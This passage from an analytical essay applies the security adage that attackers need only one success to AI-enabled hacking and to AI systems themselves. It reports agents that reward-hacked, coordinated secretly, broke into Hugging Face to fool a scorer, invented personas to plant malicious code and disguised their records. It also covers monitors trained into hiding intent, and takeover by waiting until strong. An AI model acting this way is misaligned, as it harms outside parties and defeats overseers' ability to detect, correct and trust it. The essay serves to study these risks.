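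The NCSC said that the attackers in the cases it described were exploiting years of neglect, such as weak passwords and forgotten systems, which AI can find in minutes. It said they weren't using new flaws, or even known flaws that the victims had failed to patch. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the fear that AI will flood the world with zero-days. Herley and Allodi would expect it, since attackers who get a cheaper tool will first use it on the easiest targets. It also fits part of what Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2025, that AI would make it worthwhile to exploit simple weaknesses that nobody had bothered to look for.

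According to AISI, which Mathur quotes, an attacker who wants to use the strongest models in this way still has to get past the developers' safeguards and monitoring, gain a foothold in the network, and then avoid or outpace anyone watching it.

The safeguards are the least secure of these. AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Open models barely resisted the tests, and their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. The comparison was with closed models from before that jump in ability, so it doesn't show that an open model will match Mythos Preview within seven months. Attackers may not need to wait for one. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC found attackers combine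 their tools with cheap open models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers.

### Have attacks increased?

The NCSC handled fewer serious incidents in the year to the end of August 2026 than in the previous year, although the number should be rising if AI has removed the main obstacle to attacks. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. In the previous year, it supported 429 cases and classed 204 as nationally significant.

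The difficulty of building exploits may never have been what held most attackers back. Models became much better at building them in the spring of 2026, yet the NCSC's count of serious incidents fell. Garrity's figures for the first half of the year showed no jump in the number of new flaws attackers exploited soon after publication, and in Verizon's latest report the median ransom had fallen slightly. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing program, phishing, misuse of a real account, or a remote-access service.

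These figures may instead be too early to show AI's effect. The NCSC's year ended on 31 August, just before it began to see the rise in AI-driven attacks, and Verizon's data stop in October 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, more than halfway through the NCSC's year, and at first only selected organisations could use it. The fall in serious incidents may also partly reflect which cases the NCSC took on and how it classified them. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* covers attacks linked to those states between January and May 2026, but without an earlier count it is impossible to tell whether 200 is an increase.

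The second reading seems better for simple attacks, because the NCSC has now seen those increase. There is less reason to expect a similar jump in attacks that need a large payment at the end or months of hiding, since AI has reduced those costs less. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing what they want. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, expects hackers to be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. The power station that can stop its controllers for repairs only once a year would be an obvious target.

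## When the adversary is an AI system searching for a way round its limits

People directed all the attacks in the last section, even when AI did most of the work. An AI system can also look for ways round its limits without a criminal or spy directing it, because a forbidden route is the easiest way to finish a task. Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, think the maxim fits this case better than it fits thieves.

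### Search without malice

The best-known statement of their argument is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In it, a security professional called Coral starts from the familiar point that an intelligent opponent can find faults that random use would almost never reach, as the bookmakers did with their day-long calls.

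Coral adds that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Optimization here means any process that systematically favours some outcomes over others. An AI system needs no ill will towards its makers to find a way round its limits. If its training or planning favours whatever scores highest, it will tend to end up in the rare cases where an outcome scores highly but isn't what its makers want.

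Suppose an AI system can choose among 1,000 strategies. The scoring rule gives 999 harmless ones up to 90 points each and mistakenly gives a harmful one 100. A system that picks at random chooses the harmful strategy 0.1% of the time. One that compares ten random strategies and picks the highest-scoring chooses it 1% of the time, and one that compares all 1,000 always chooses it. Scoring the other 999 more accurately wouldn't help. As the search gets stronger, the outcome depends less on the average quality of the safeguards, until it depends only on their worst mistake.

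Yudkowsky therefore doubts that piling up precautions helps much. If a programmer hides an encrypted password file in one place and the key in another, an intruder who can read one can probably read the other. Hiding seven keys in seven places would be little better, because a common-mode failure could expose them all. Coral would rather store only hashes of the passwords, so that the system stays safe even if somebody reads the file. She accepts extra layers as a fallback, but wants one main defence that rests on as few assumptions as possible.

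Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. Its makers shouldn't have to guess how fast it could improve, or count on an operator to press a button in time. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it. It should use only methods that people have approved, rather than any method that isn't forbidden. Above all, it should never run "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty".

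So Yudkowsky takes the maxim as a reason to avoid a contest with the AI, rather than try to win one by closing every hole. *AI safety mindset*, an article that draws the same comparison with computer security, similarly describes the task as configuring a very capable AI so that it doesn't become adversarial.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares used computer security again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as one of several engineering problems they compare with alignment. They take from it the lesson that a clever search finds the unusual cases designers overlooked. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book isn't filled with the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They write for Mechanize, a company whose work such arguments condemn, so they have an interest in the dispute. But they are right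 that a comparison can't show how often AI systems search for holes, or what happens when they do.

### Is a model in training like an attacker?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that training a model is unlike defending a computer against an outside attacker, so instincts from computer security are a poor guide to it. Yudkowsky worries that a model trained to predict people's preferences will look for ways to make its predictions easier. Pope replies that such a model makes predictions without having prediction as a goal, just as people have good eyesight without making it their life's aim to see well.

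Pope also stresses how much control the trainers have. A person comes to crave ice cream only after eating some and enjoying it, so preventing the enjoyment prevents the craving. Likewise, a model learns a bad habit from training only if training rewards the habit. A developer can decide what its scoring rule rewards, whereas a bank can't decide what burglars will enjoy. The developer can also copy the model, test it a million times and go back to an earlier version.

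Some people who take the security lessons seriously doubt how far they apply to AI alignment. A security practitioner, discussing his essay *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, calls alignment an "oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and can imagine somebody solving it before anyone solves software security.

I think Pope's point about control is right only for rewards the trainers understand. They can withhold the reward for a behaviour once they know it is cheating. Until then, the training process itself searches for ways round the limits, and it will strengthen any behaviour that scores well, whether or not the model has goals. That is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. It doesn't follow that every model will become an adversary, and Yudkowsky and Pope still disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

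The economic replies to the maxim rest on assumptions about attackers and repairs, and these hold to different degrees for a model that is still in training and for an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself:

| Assumption | Model in training | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs a profit | No, a higher score is enough | No, finishing the task is enough |
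| Each attempt costs the attacker something | Hardly anything, since the developer pays | Some of a limited budget of time and computing |
| A detected failure is costly | Only if the trainers impose a penalty | Sometimes, if people stop the agent |
| Layers fail independently | Often not, since one search works on all of them | Sometimes, especially when a person is one of the layers |
| A repair reaches every copy | Yes, if retraining really repairs the model | Yes for a model the developer runs, no for one people have downloaded |

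### Exploiting a flawed score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the rule has a flaw, training may reward the model for exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model trained to repair a program may learn to make the tests report success without fixing the program.

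Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to exploit a flaw and scores better than honest work. In 100,000 attempts, this is more than 99.99% likely to happen at least once. If each round of training then doubles the odds of the behaviour, it will appear in about 45% of attempts after 13 rounds and 99% after 20. Herley's thief went out of business when 99 attempts in 100 failed, but training can continue even when 9,999 in 10,000 fail, because the developer pays for the computing.

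Trainers can make cheating less attractive by penalising it when they catch it. Let h be the chance that honest work earns the reward, s the chance that cheating earns it unnoticed, d the chance that the trainers catch the cheating, and F the penalty as a multiple of the reward. Training then favours cheating when

s − d × F > h

If honest work succeeds 10% of the time and cheating 15%, cheating earns more reward on average when there is no penalty. With a penalty equal to the reward, honest work earns more once the trainers catch just over 5% of cheating attempts. If the task can't be done honestly, they have to catch more than 15% to make cheating a losing choice. So cheating should be most common on tasks the model can't do honestly, and a modest chance of punishment can deter much of it, provided the penalty leads the model to cheat less rather than just hide its cheating.

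An evaluation in June 2026 shows how often a strong model now takes such routes. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task ruled out. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

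| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software, and it doesn't regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is about the same as that for Claude Opus 4.6. A careless scorer could therefore have mistaken a model about as capable as an existing one for one that could do nearly seven weeks of a person's work.

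When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of its informative long tasks. The formula would predict this if those were the tasks the model was least able to do honestly. But METR was testing the model, not training it, so this isn't direct evidence of what training rewarded. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions and prompts can affect how much a model cheats.

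The maxim fits this case well. A flaw doesn't have to be profitable to be exploited, attempts take the system almost no effort, and a second check added to the scoring rule is one more thing for the same search to get past. The main difference from ordinary security favours the defender, because trainers own the system they are defending against and can examine every attempt if they have the time.

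### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026, a case of reward hacking turned into an attack on another company. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

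Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents then found they could leave messages for one another through the shared service from which they all got software. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nearly all of these agents were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

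They weren't after money, and they weren't mainly after the answers either. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) reports that within four hours they had a way to work out the flag for any task. But from a paper about the test, they had concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who hadn't used the right vulnerability. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. (These counts come from an AI classifier that the investigators had no time to check carefully.)

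OpenAI wasn't running any such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Because they imagined a check, they passed up the easy cheat and looked for a worse one. Barring a basement window works against a burglar because the remaining ways in take more effort than the goods are worth. These agents had large budgets and no other use for them, so blocking the easiest route only moved their search to the next one.

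Herley's profit condition would have been a poor guide to Hugging Face's risk. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. A criminal paying for each hour would have wanted a better reason. The chance of failure also did not restrain agents that already expected to fail. Some had seen a flag by improper means and thought the scorer would disqualify them. Other agents recruited them for experiments that could wreck the recruits' runs. One recruit, which had a very large budget left, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

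That fits the formula for cheating, with h close to zero. It also shows that a penalty stops working when an agent expects to fail whatever it does, because the agent has nothing left to lose.

The agents still had to get through many steps, and many of them failed. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack but never managed to substitute them for the real ones. The investigators found no case of an agent erasing earlier parts of its record. One agent crashed permanently while testing an idea for the others, and the survivors warned everyone not to repeat the test. Unlike the intruders in Lohn's model, the agents on this board could share what they learned from one failure with hundreds of others.

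Ethical objections rarely stopped the agents from taking part. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. At most six of the agents in the records considered telling a human, and none did.

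The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could redact what they published. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably or exaggerated their skill. The main events are still well documented, because most of the agents' own messages survive.

AISI found a smaller case in its own tests later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a cyber security challenge. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the Internet:

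| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about one run in five for Mythos 5. The figures can't give a general rate, though, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents picked up accounts and material it had left behind.

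In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Another member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff then noticed unusual traffic leaving the test system and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm.

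This supports the reply that an attack must succeed at every step. The maintainer was an independent layer because he or she didn't depend on AISI's network or monitoring, and the person with the isolated environment was another. But AISI thinks that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The alert also came late, on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

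An agent has less to lose from being caught than a person does. A human fraudster who fails risks prison and a ruined reputation, while this agent could consider making up another identity. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of malicious contributions would almost certainly let at least one of 100 independent attempts through. Rejecting a contribution protects the project for long only if it leads somebody to stop the agent, as AISI did.

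Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because the agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set. AISI had given it open Internet access, turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But in others, it went outside the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

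Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards off. They are good evidence of what current agents can do under pressure, but much weaker evidence of how often agents will exceed their limits in ordinary tasks such as booking a flight.

### Retraining as a repair

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace or withdraw every copy at once, avoiding the patch lag that router makers face. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage.

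Repairing the surroundings of a model is less reliable. On 4 July, before the attack, agents' heavy use of the shared software service had caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, dealt with a flaw that had given an agent administrator's access, and wiped the messages that agents had left for each other. It restarted the tests on the 7th. New agents were leaving messages again within 20 hours, and by the 13th they had regained administrator's access. Rediscovery is much likelier here than among human researchers, because thousands of copies of one model search in much the same way. If one copy can find a hole, another very likely will. (That also helps a developer who runs the same search first, on purpose, and fixes what it finds.)

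Retraining the model to stop looking for a way round its limits is the obvious remedy, but it is harder to verify than a software patch, which a programmer can read and check against the old attack. Nobody can tell exactly what a retrained model has learned by inspecting it. It may have learned not to cheat, or only not to cheat in ways its trainers notice.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the trainers' monitor catches 80 of those 100. The trainers then retrain the model until the monitor catches none. The model might still cheat in 20 runs if it stopped the kind of cheating the monitor can detect, or in 60 if half of the 80 cases changed into a form the monitor misses, and the monitor's count would be zero in both cases.

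*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a second model read the chain of thought of a model in training, meaning the reasoning that model wrote out before acting. This detected reward hacking much better than watching the model's actions alone. The researchers then made the monitor's assessment part of the reward. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much, it kept hacking at a significant rate and stopped writing down that it intended to.

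Researchers at Anthropic also found evidence on both sides. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking and trained it on real coding tasks that had exploitable flaws. The model learned to exploit the flaws, and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Standard safety training in chat-style conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the reward hacking.

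The Hugging Face records fit this pattern, but they are weaker evidence for it. The agents worked hard to disguise their recorded actions, which they thought a scorer would read, but did little to hide their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. If so, the agents had learned which parts of their work to expect someone to score, and they disguised those parts.

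There are also signs that training can instil real but narrow restraint. One agent on the board asked whether it might e-mail a researcher for access to some data. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the exposed passwords used to get into Hugging Face. If training explains the veto, the restraint it taught covered e-mailing a stranger for access but not breaking into a company.

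METR takes GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as a reassuring sign, because OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR give this worry some support, as they included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. But the argument also makes it hard for a developer to accept good behaviour as proof that a repair has worked.

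The two experiments suggest that correcting a flawed score is a better repair than punishing whatever a monitor sees. Correcting the score removes the reward for exploiting it, as in Pope's example of the ice cream, so the model gains nothing by hiding. If trainers leave the flaw in place and rely on punishment, the model can still gain by getting past the monitor. Correcting the score is much closer to a shared patch, but it is also harder, because trainers have to find the flaw first. If they try to find every flaw, they face the problem the maxim describes, since the model needs only one that they missed.

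Nobody outside OpenAI knows which kind of repairs it is planning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the cause.

### If one success is enough

Most businesses don't try to stop every theft. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, had worked for a consultancy that saw how big companies handle fraud. Their precautions were often poor, but the losses were a tiny part of their costs, so the companies may not have been making a mistake. The commenter then asked whether the number and power of the fraudsters would suddenly increase.

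People who fear very capable AI expect it to be an attacker that needs to succeed only once. A thief has to make money on average, year after year, but low average returns wouldn't deter an AI system that could take control of the computers and people able to stop it with a single success. Herley accepts that his argument fails when the prize is infinitely valuable.

But such a system would still have to avoid being stopped before it succeeded. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of complete success and a chance d of a detection that ends the matter. The chance that it ever succeeds is

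s / (s + d)

If s is one in 10,000 and d is 5%, this comes to about 0.2%, however many attempts the system is willing to make. If it can wait until s is 50%, the chance rises to 91%. So a system that behaves well until it is strong enough is more dangerous than one that tries constantly. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* satirizes the hope that training will prevent this. A man warns his demon captors that slaves will obey while they are weak and revolt when they are strong. A demon beats him for saying so, and concludes that the problem is solved because it has trained him not to think that way.

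The reply is that growing strong enough also takes many steps, and people may notice some of them. An AI system would have to acquire money, computers or helpers, keep them, and hide its purpose throughout, and it could fail at any of these. The two incidents of July 2026 give this reply some support, because the agents were clumsy, left enormous records and lost their access within days. They are weaker evidence that the reply holds for a system that plans better, works faster than its monitors or holds back until it is ready. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get.

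Early failures protect people only if someone acts on them. The models involved in the Hugging Face attack had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before they used one to break into another company.
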